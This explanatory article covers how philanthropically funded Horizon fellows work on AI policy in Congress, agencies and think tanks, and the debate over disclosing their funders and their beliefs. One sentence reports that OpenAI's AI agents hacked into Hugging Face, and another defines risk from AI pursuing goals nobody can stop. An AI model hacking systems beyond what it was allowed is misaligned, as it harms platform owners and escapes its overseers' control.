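# Disclosure of funding and beliefs by philanthropically funded AI policy fellows in the US government

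## How outside money pays for AI advisers in government

In Washington, a fellow is someone who works for a limited term in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank while an outside organisation pays the salary. Since 2022, Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has helped to pay for fellows who work on artificial intelligence policy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded fellows mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that selects, trains and pays them.

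The arrangement drew wide attention in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money covered the pay of more than a dozen such fellows (as summarized by Fortune, 2023). The debate since then has conflated whether fellows should disclose who pays them with whether they should disclose what they believe about the dangers of AI.

### Why offices borrow their experts

Few people on Capitol Hill work on AI full time. In October 2026, no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was then recruiting for what looked like the first such job. In most offices, AI is one of several subjects a staffer covers. Technical knowledge comes from committee staff, who write briefings that members' aides adapt to their member's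 priorities. The majority party hires most of these committee experts, so members who are in the minority or not on the relevant committees have little expertise to draw on.

A fellow works in a government office that doesn't pay their salary. This arrangement is common and much older than the concern with AI. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), a list for people seeking such posts, includes a health policy fellowship from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and an energy and environment fellowship from NOAA, the federal oceans agency.

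Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described the shortage in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that when he helped start and staff the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, candidates who knew the technology well were risky hires because they had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He blamed the shortage partly on pay but more on culture, because engineers and government hiring managers have different professional backgrounds and do not find each other. He also conceded that fellowships are not a long-term solution, because they are too small and the government needs permanent staff with this expertise.

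### The foundation and its cause

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Its staff research causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said the couple had given over $4 billion through it (Coefficient Giving 2025). Other donors added more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. Most of its causes are unrelated to AI, and it has funded malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals and advocacy for more housing. It has also had dealings with the AI industry, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017.

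Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The foundation takes a similar approach, comparing causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. Some of the movement has concluded by similar reasoning that catastrophic risks deserve priority, since they threaten very many people and attract few donors. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described preventing an AI apocalypse as one of the movement's top priorities by late 2023.

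Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People might use AI to cause such harm, for instance by designing a pathogen, or AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended and nobody can stop. Coefficient Giving also makes an economic argument for philanthropy in this area: a company that advances AI benefits immediately, while the risks are distant and uncertain and fall on others. Critics of the foundation's network argued in 2023 that it focused on long-term risks at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was not a catastrophe, but a congressional adviser who worries about loss of control can now cite actual incidents.

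### From a pilot project to a separate organisation

The fellowship started inside Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot had no experience running a nonprofit and no tax-exempt organization to receive money, so the foundation agreed to incubate the project for a trial round. He says he ran it independently. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class and published the names of the 15 fellows, along with the office or think tank each had joined.

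Open Philanthropy's grant page lists the $2.9 million as going to individual fellows, some of their hosts and the costs of the programme, and does not mention Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* nevertheless calls it seed funding for Horizon. Because Open Philanthropy both chose the cause and ran the placements, the first class of fellows had fewer organisations above them than later classes did. Open Philanthropy still had some control over placements a year later. Under *Technology Policy Fellowship*, its call for the 2023 class, the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all had to agree to any renewal.

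Horizon came into being as a legal entity in 2022. In its first tax return, which Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces, it reported two employees, a board of three and one main activity, screening applications for the fellowship. Its accounts since then look like this:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $0.22 million | $11.72 million |
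| 2023 | $4.35 million | $4.21 million | $11.88 million |
| 2024 | $13.09 million | $5.24 million | $19.95 million |

Horizon's large revenue figure for 2022 almost certainly reflects the Good Ventures grant. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, shows a single payment of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and dates it to 2023, as does the Washington Examiner. But Horizon's entire revenue in 2023 was well under half that amount. Its revenue in 2022 was $11,937,990, which is exactly the Good Ventures payment plus the $100,000 that Grantable lists for 2022 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon held nearly all of it in cash on 31 December 2022. The public copy of the tax return omits donors' names, so this is an inference from the matching sums, though another explanation seems unlikely.

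Horizon's entire first-year income may have come from Good Ventures and a fund with Open Philanthropy in its name. Horizon recorded the money as free of donor restrictions, meaning that the terms of the gift did not tie it to a particular use. The accounts would not show a donor's hopes for how the money would be used. The Good Ventures grant made up about 40% of Horizon's revenue over the three years to 2024.

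The rest is harder to trace. After Good Ventures, the largest funders on Grantable's list are the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). All three host donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to the host, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. The public filings name only the host. These three hosts account for more than half of the money on the list, so the filings don't show who chose to support Horizon with most of it. Horizon's other named donors include the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

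The programme has grown quickly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had another 35 in training for 2026, its largest class so far. Elsewhere in the advertisement it claims over 100 fellows, which presumably includes the 35.

### One placement, from grant to desk

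The funder gives money to Horizon, the placement organisation, before anyone applies. Binghamton University passed on Horizon's terms for its 2027 class to students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Under those terms, applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026.

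Training is part-time and mostly remote, and runs from January to March. It covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing, and ends with a weekend in Washington with people who work in technology policy. Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them practice for interviews. The host offices decide whom to accept. Nearly every fellow finds a place, and most get several offers. Once a fellow starts work, usually in summer, Horizon pays the salary and the host office supervises and directs all of the fellow's work.

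Horizon pays a standard fellow $130,000 a year, a junior fellow $78,000 and a senior fellow, a new category, $190,000 or more. Each also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A standard fellow therefore costs Horizon around $150,000 a year before training. The standard salary was $105,000 in 2023, when Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that the programme drew people who would never accept a government wage afterwards. Junior fellows serve six months and the others twelve, with a possible second term.

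Under these terms, neither Horizon nor its donors give the fellow instructions at work. Any influence they have must come earlier, from how they choose fellows, what they teach them and which offices they introduce them to, or from what fellows expect to gain by staying on good terms with them. In its call for 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for people with an interest in, experience with or expertise on the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and it pointed applicants to its own account of its priorities. That wording would tend to attract people who take catastrophic scenarios seriously, though someone who thinks them far-fetched could also meet the description. In its current notice, Horizon uses no such phrase and asks for expertise in a technology.

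A placement often leads to a permanent job. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. An earlier profile, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100% of those who had finished. Once the government employs a former fellow, the outside salary stops, so a rule that covers only current outside pay no longer applies to them.

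### Congress, agencies and think tanks

Ten of the 15 Horizon fellows of 2022 worked at think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Three worked in federal agencies and two in the Senate, one with Senator Martin Heinrich and one with the Commerce subcommittee on space and science. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests that Congress has remained the smaller part of the programme.

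Congressional fellows work most closely on lawmaking. They research policy, brief members, prepare hearings and help draft bills, and they must follow House or Senate ethics rules. Fellows in agencies may write policy documents, coordinate with other departments and brief senior officials, and they are subject to executive-branch ethics law. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, agencies can borrow staff from a nonprofit, which can keep paying them.

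Think-tank fellows publish research and talk to policymakers from outside government. Government ethics rules do not apply to them, and how much readers learn about their funding depends on the think tank. The same donor may also fund both the fellow and the think tank. CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, hosted one of the 2022 fellows. Horizon also lets a fellow spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, still paid by the same organization but under different rules.

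### Telling whom, and telling what

A fellow's funding is on the public record, at least as far back as the donor-advised funds, but the people who deal with the fellow may not know about it. A supervisor who takes on a fellow without paying a salary knows that someone else pays it, and will normally know that it is Horizon, but may have no idea who finances Horizon. The senator or agency head who reads the fellow's memo may not even know that the author is a fellow. Open Philanthropy put profiles of its first class of fellows on its website, including their host offices, but a lobbyist meeting one of those fellows, or a voter reading about a bill, had no particular reason to look for them. One person can therefore truthfully say that a placement was public, and another that nobody knew about it, because they have different audiences in mind.

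Fellows' beliefs are not on record anywhere, and the funder's name is a poor guide to them. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments about AI. A staffer on a government salary can also be convinced that AI may kill everyone. Full disclosure of Horizon's donors would therefore not reliably show a senator what a fellow believes, nor would asking the fellow about AI risk reveal who pays.

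Who receives a disclosure matters even more for beliefs than for money. A supervisor can ask about a fellow's beliefs in an interview, as employers do with anyone whose judgement they will rely on, and a member of Congress can ask an adviser what assumptions lie behind a recommendation. Requiring a temporary employee to publish personal convictions about the future of humanity would be much more demanding.

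## The case that the placements hid a conflict of interest

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation of the fellowships on 13 October 2023, a few weeks after the Senate began holding listening sessions with technology executives about AI. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI rules with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Politico found that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow paid with Open Philanthropy's money, working on AI or something close to it. A fourth fellow worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had recently proposed licensing for AI developers. That fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, which would presumably need such a licence. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023), listed the other fellows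 Politico found, who worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees.

The fellows were few in a Congress that employs thousands of people, but the report was alarming because of where they worked. Politico described them as already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. That fits the job Open Philanthropy had advertised, which included building coalitions as well as drafting bills. According to the biography Open Philanthropy published, the fellow who joined Heinrich's office in 2022 supported the senator's technology and energy work and the Senate AI Caucus.

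Bordelon worked from documents and interviews. The main critics he named were a former congressman, a government watchdog and two computer scientists, all from outside the offices concerned. They were well placed to judge the arrangement and its risks, but less able to know what any one fellow had done. They also made separate complaints, which later accounts tended to treat as one.

### A funder behind an intermediary

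David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary between the donor and the fellow. He compared the arrangement to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for fellows through another organisation. A senator would want to know that an aide on Middle East policy was paid with AIPAC's money, however able and honest the aide, and routing the money through an institute with a neutral name would make that harder to notice. The objection holds even if the donor gives the fellow no orders, because the people relying on the fellow's advice would still lack a fact they would have used in weighing it.

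The programme's history gives this some support. The first class held the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, so anyone who read a fellow's full title in 2022 learned who the funder was. A year later the title named the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had by then become a separate organisation. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in The New American, quotes Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, as saying that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the foundation until that point. Starting a nonprofit this way is ordinary and needn't have had anything to do with hiding the donor, but a busy chief of staff could no longer learn who the funder was from a fellow's title.

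Open Philanthropy already planned to use intermediaries before Horizon existed. In its advertisement for the first class, it said that it would pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required or preferred. Some hosts may have had legal or administrative reasons for wanting a partner to pay the fellow, and others may have preferred to keep the foundation's name off the payroll. The advertisement doesn't show which reason applied.

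But a donor who funds an intermediary does not always pay for the people it places in government. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Ben Buchanan, who directed a project at the Georgetown think tank CSET, went to work for the Biden administration on loan. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his time in government. Skaggs's complaint about hidden pay therefore does not apply to Buchanan, though one could still worry about his loyalty to a think tank that depended on one donor.

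### Fellows working on their backers' concerns

Tim Stretton runs the congressional oversight work of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress, where they might write the laws for their own field. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. His objection would stand even if every fellow disclosed their donor. He wanted congressional offices to keep fellows off issues in which their backers have a stake.

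A conflict of interest in this sense exists when something, such as a salary or the hope of a later job, risks bending the judgement an adviser owes to a member of Congress. It doesn't require anyone to have misbehaved. The fellow in Blumenthal's office is the best example. Someone who has just left OpenAI may know more than anyone else in the building about how a licensing scheme would work, but may also have friends and career prospects at a company the scheme would govern, and habits of thought formed there. Stretton's remedy is workable in that case, since the office could give licensing to someone else. It would be drastic if it also covered the foundation's interests. Open Philanthropy counted the social effects of AI among its top priorities, so a fellow taken on for AI expertise could hardly work on AI at all.

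Two years later, the Washington Examiner found examples in Horizon's own publicity of the kind of work Stretton had in mind. One profile was of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls", meaning limits on selling advanced chips to China. Another was of a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, who had studied how they might reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Many effective altruists favour such controls. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

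The Examiner also looked at Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, and he later introduced the GAIN AI Act on chip sales. The paper asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no response, so the only evidence of the fellow's influence is the timing. National security hawks also want export controls, for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and Banks might well have done the same without a fellow.

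Export controls fit Stretton's rule better than they fit his description of the problem. He spoke of the AI industry placing its people in Congress, but these controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and Banks's letters targeted Nvidia. Any backer's interest here is mostly the foundation's interest in seeing its view of AI risk prevail. That is much more debatable as a conflict of interest than a former OpenAI employee working on OpenAI's licence.

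Some people inside the movement also took the industry connection seriously. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter thought there was "a conversation to be had" about funders who try to influence AI companies from within. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that many of the movement's institutions would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI because they could lose influence by doing so. If she is right, closeness to the companies affects what the network will support, and Congress can hear less about a pause even if no fellow takes instructions from anyone.

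### Long-term risks and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that the network was drawing Congress's attention away from harms that AI was already causing and towards speculative ones. Venkatasubramanian had helped to write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with issues such as algorithmic discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

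Members of Congress have time for only a few technology bills, and they have so little expertise that they rely on whoever can explain the subject. If the people explaining it think mostly about catastrophe, members will favour rules meant to prevent it, such as licences for the most powerful models, and put off rules on biased hiring software or faulty facial recognition. Politico added that the neglected rules were more likely to restrict companies in the near term.

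Raji went further. As The New American retold it, she held that Open Philanthropy was pushing for licensing because few companies could meet the requirements, and those few were in the foundation's own network. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. Her argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that licensing favours large incumbents, is a common view of licensing in general and would hold whatever anyone's motives were. The second is that the foundation wanted licensing for this reason, but a foundation that sincerely feared catastrophe would have supported the same policy.

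The critics' complaint about attention is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe which bills Congress would have taken up without the fellows. The fellows' backgrounds offer a little evidence. By Open Philanthropy's description, five of the first 15 worked on biosecurity and ten on AI. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI for the Census Bureau and organised for a group called Data for Black Lives. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in government technology. Julia Pan, whom the foundation placed with a Senate Commerce subcommittee, had been a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission and had researched AI ethics. The other Senate fellow, Max Katz in Heinrich's office, was an astrophysicist who had come from Nvidia. Several of these fellows could probably have told a senator something about present harms, but someone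 who once studied bias can still believe that other dangers are larger.

### A shared outlook

The claim that the network was uniform in outlook drew on how the foundation recruited. Politico cited an August 2022 document in which the programme said it sought candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests. In the same document, the programme said it did not require them to hold a particular worldview. These statements are compatible, since people can be interested in the same subject and disagree about it.

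The foundation's public advertisements were blunter than the passage Politico quoted. When Open Philanthropy announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, the first of the three things it looked for, beyond the right seniority, was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and people who hold it often worry about human extinction. The fellowship's stated aim was to enlarge the community of people working where US policy overlapped with the foundation's longtermist work. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread that August, someone asked how the programme differed from established fellowships. Its staff replied that they expected the fellow's experience to be much the same, but that one difference was in selection, because they were "particularly excited"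 to support people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. The application form asked candidates to explain how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2022) had dropped the word "longtermist" from its forum post. It now wanted sufficient alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks, again as the first criterion listed. The foundation's website kept the milder wording about long-term societal impacts, so readers of a forum for effective altruists got a more candid account of the criteria than a congressional aide would have got from the official page.

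These advertisements are the critics' best evidence, partly because of their timing. Only two classes had started work by October 2023, and the foundation had advertised for both under its own name, listing alignment among the criteria. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows, and Horizon has since stated that it does not screen for ideological alignment. Both statements may be true of Horizon once it ran its own admissions, but they are hard to reconcile with the published terms under which the fellows in Politico's report had applied, regardless of who read the applications.

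It is unclear how strictly anyone applied the criterion. In the 2022 post, the foundation followed it with a long explanation of what it meant "in practice", which covers only communication, experience and the ability to work with people one disagrees with, and describes no test of belief. The first class doesn't appear to have been strictly selected for belief either. Three of the 15 had worked at institutes known for studying catastrophic or very long-term risks: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The others' backgrounds ranged from pharmaceutical consulting to the Peace Corps. As a group, the fellows most likely leaned towards the foundation's concerns but were far from unanimous about them.

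### From "little-known" to "covert"

Politico accurately called Horizon "little-known". Four days later Lazzaro, summarising Politico's report, wrote that an organisation backed by billionaires was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". The summary presented an obscure organisation as a covert one but offered no new evidence of concealment.

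Others went further that month. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) claimed that the foundation's money was being "laundered" through Horizon to protect the profits of Silicon Valley incumbents and investors. But laundering means disguising where money came from, and Open Philanthropy had publicly attached its name to the first class of fellows. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, emphasised that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. It also reproduced Horizon's public announcement of its new fellows, which fits poorly with the idea of secrecy.

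Politico was partly to blame for this. The member who opened the forum thread on its report thought it implied that Open Philanthropy and effective altruism were "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". That member obviously sympathized with the accused, but the later writers had evidently picked up the same implication.

The story kept returning and grew to include more people. The New York Post revived it in March 2024. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* cast suspicion on people including Edouard Harris, the co-author of a report on AI, who denied being one of the "doomers". The writer inferred his views from his years on an online forum and a past collaboration with a research institute. This is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs and has no bearing on who pays a congressional salary. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's article of November 2025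 avoided the language of secrecy and laid out grants, placements and career histories. It repeated Stretton's two-year-old quotation without dating it, but it also printed Horizon's reply and a source's account of the range of views among the fellows.

That same month David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) described this as a claim about a $1 billion plot by a shadow network of billionaires. Stretton and Raji had feared that the network would protect AI companies from regulation that would hurt them, whereas Sacks thought it was turning the public against the technology. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by a campaign group, combines the two accusations, claiming that donors and people connected with the AI company Anthropic have "quietly built" a political machine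 whose regulatory agenda is aimed at the Trump administration. The same few fellowships can illustrate all of these stories because there is so little evidence of whose interests they served.

### What was public, and what was not

It is easier to check whether anyone hid the placements than whether the placements changed policy. Before Politico's report, a reader could have learned the following from a web search.

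| Question | Public answer by 13 October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Did Open Philanthropy pay for fellows in government? | Yes. It advertised the programme by August 2021. |
| Who at the foundation was responsible? | Luke Muehlhauser, whom the programme's staff named in the 2021 question-and-answer thread. |
| What kind of person did it want? | Its posts of 2021 and 2022 set out the criteria, including alignment with its priorities. |
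| Who were the first 15 fellows, and where did they work? | Its website gave their names, careers and host offices by August 2022. |
| Who trained the congressional fellows? | An "institutional partner" that the foundation's application pages did not name. |
| Did Horizon have fellows in Congress in 2023? | Yes. Horizon announced this on social media on 22 August 2023. |
| What did each fellow work on? | A line or two at most in the first class's biographies. |

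For the first class, "covert" is wrong. The foundation had published the Heinrich placement more than a year before Politico reported on his office. Open Philanthropy's forum post of August 2022 did list every host of its first fellows except the two in the Senate. This is weak evidence of concealment, since the post linked to the fellows' biographies, which named both. But a reader who saw only the list would not have known that the programme had placed fellows in Congress.

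Less is on record about the class of 2023. Horizon's August announcement referred in general terms to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, linked to more about its fellows' careers, and did not mention the foundation in the text of the post. Someone who met a Horizon fellow in Rounds's office and did not already know of the connection to the foundation would have had to look for it.

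Horizon was also less forthcoming about money than about people. In a November 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Zwetsloot acknowledged "launch grants" from Open Philanthropy, but the published version gives no amount. An editor's note names two other supporters. One of them, the Maurice Amado Foundation, gave $10,000 in 2023, according to Grantable, far less than the Good Ventures grant. In 2025, Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum, but the printed reply names none of them.

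Open Philanthropy wrote its posts for would-be applicants and its grant pages for people who follow philanthropy, so this public material does not answer Skaggs's complaint. How much of that complaint holds depends on whether Horizon or the fellows told the host offices about the funder, which is unclear from the press accounts.

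## The programmes' defence and the comparison with other fellowships

Horizon, the foundation and the host offices defended the fellowships by arguing that no outsider controls what a fellow does and that, without fellows, Congress would rely more on lobbyists. Nobody whom Politico quoted in October 2023 said whether the senators knew who was behind Horizon.

### What Horizon and its funder said

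Remco Zwetsloot answered the conflict-of-interest charge in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, saying the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct anyone to a particular congressional office, and its fellows disagreed about existential danger. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, stressed its separation from Horizon and said it also funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

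Zwetsloot went further seven weeks later in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said that under its fundraising policy, Horizon works independently of its donors and turns away any who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decide together what the fellows work on. In the early classes, this work ranged from auditing AI tools for equity to studying biotechnology research in Russia, and one fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

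The fundraising policy would stop a chipmaker from paying for a fellow to loosen export controls. It does less about a donor like Open Philanthropy, which could hope that more people in Congress will take catastrophic risk seriously without caring which bills they write. The foundation's early advertisements cast doubt on Zwetsloot's statement about screening.

His statement about offices is better supported, because fellows choose among the offers they receive, according to the terms that Opportunity Desk (2025) reposted for applicants. There is also a plausible innocent explanation for why all three of Schumer's lieutenants on AI had Horizon fellows. Offices writing AI bills are the most likely to want help with AI, and people who care about AI will want to work there. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs a much older fellowship, placed AI fellows with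 two of the same three senators that month.

Horizon has been legally separate from the foundation since 2022, but in 2023 neither man would say how much it still depended on the foundation's money. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said the amount spent on fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million was "in flux", because it depended on how many fellows and hosts extended for another year. By then Horizon had almost certainly received the Good Ventures grant, which was about four times as large as the first.

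Horizon's senior director for programmes had, like Zwetsloot, worked at CSET, and CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. These personal ties are compatible with the "hands-off" relationship that Zwetsloot described, since a foundation that already knows and trusts the people running a programme has little reason to interfere.

In late 2025 Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, and that host organisations entirely drive the fellows' work. The claim about fellows has decent support. Some have written against apocalyptic arguments, and others are at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The claim about donors is harder to judge. Grantable lists 11 grantmakers, but most of the money came from Good Ventures and from donor-advised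 funds, whose clients could have any politics.

### What the host offices said

Most of the offices that replied to Politico said their own people were in charge. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson called him "the decider" and said his fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers before industry, but would not say whether his fellow was helping with his plan to license AI developers. At the House Science Committee, the fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's priorities, which included innovation and American competitiveness.

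Two offices played down the connection with AI. Senator Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip manufacturing and also covers some AI research. The committee had since hired that fellow full-time. Senator Rounds's office did not respond.

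Press officers who say that the senator is in charge are probably right about how a congressional office works, though they have every reason to say so. A fellow's draft goes through senior staff before it reaches the member, and a fellow who kept pushing a private agenda would risk being ignored. But supervisors can only correct a slant they recognise. Offices take on fellows because their own staff don't know the subject well, so the offices that most need a fellow are the least able to check the advice. If supervisors knew who funds the fellow, they would at least know where to ask for a second opinion.

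### The shortage of expertise

Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices need permanent experts "in no small part to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". On this view, the realistic alternative to an outside-funded fellow is an aide who learns about AI from the companies that sell it.

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes the experience of Travis Moore, who was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Around 2013 Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, and he argues that their knowledge makes them firmer checks on special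 interests.

Companies now spend far more on influencing Congress than Horizon spends in total. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer's June 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, more than the $5.2 million Horizon spent on all its work in 2024. Companies also brief congressional staff directly. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, pointed out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but its revenue depends on the rules for selling chips.

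People can accept this argument without fearing AI. Founders Pledge, which recommended Horizon to donors, said that under 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. It argued that better-informed lawmakers would be less likely to regulate too much or too little. Most people who object to privately funded fellows agree that the government is short of AI expertise.

The argument is a convincing reason to have fellows, but it has little bearing on disclosure, because an office that badly needs an expert can have one and also know who pays them. Lobbyists' clients appear on a public register. Some fellows have also come straight from big AI companies. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about them, Zwetsloot, a former OpenAI contractor, answered that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. That is true of some people, but a supervisor would still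 want to know where a fellow had worked.

### Who else pays for congressional experts

Zwetsloot and Levine both told Politico that other groups fund technology fellows in Congress too, and named AAAS and TechCongress.

AAAS has paid for scientists to work in Congress and federal agencies for about 50 years, and placed more than 270 in 2023. Most of the money comes from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. But AAAS's "rapid response" group of AI fellows, which Bordelon described in December 2023, began after a dinner that July between the head of AAAS and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Mundie pointed out that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, by which time Congress might have written its AI laws. He then asked friends, many of whom ran technology companies,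 for money.

AAAS had six AI fellows in Senate offices by October. Five had PhDs and two had worked for big technology firms. The fellows went to Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the group's funding, and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including a small amount from Mundie. AAAS said that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or where the fellow went. Horizon gives much the same assurance about its donors, but AAAS did tell Politico what share the companies had paid.

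Tim Stretton, the watchdog who had criticised Horizon's fellows, also objected to these fellows. He compared them to Banking Committee staff paid by Bank of America or Chase. He clearly held corporate donors to the same standard as Open Philanthropy, which is a fair test of its critics.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was more open about its donors than any of the other programmes. It had two technology fellows in House offices in 2023, and their descriptions said that one was "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, still thought the arrangement was almost certainly unethical, though probably legal.

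TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 it had become an independent nonprofit and stopped taking corporate donations. Several of its funders publish their grants. Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* announced $1 million to help it expand from six fellows to 16. The Ford Foundation gave $615,000 for the year from October 2023. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 in each of 2023 and 2026, and Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* records $250,000 in 2024. The published grants do not show what share of the budget each funder covers.

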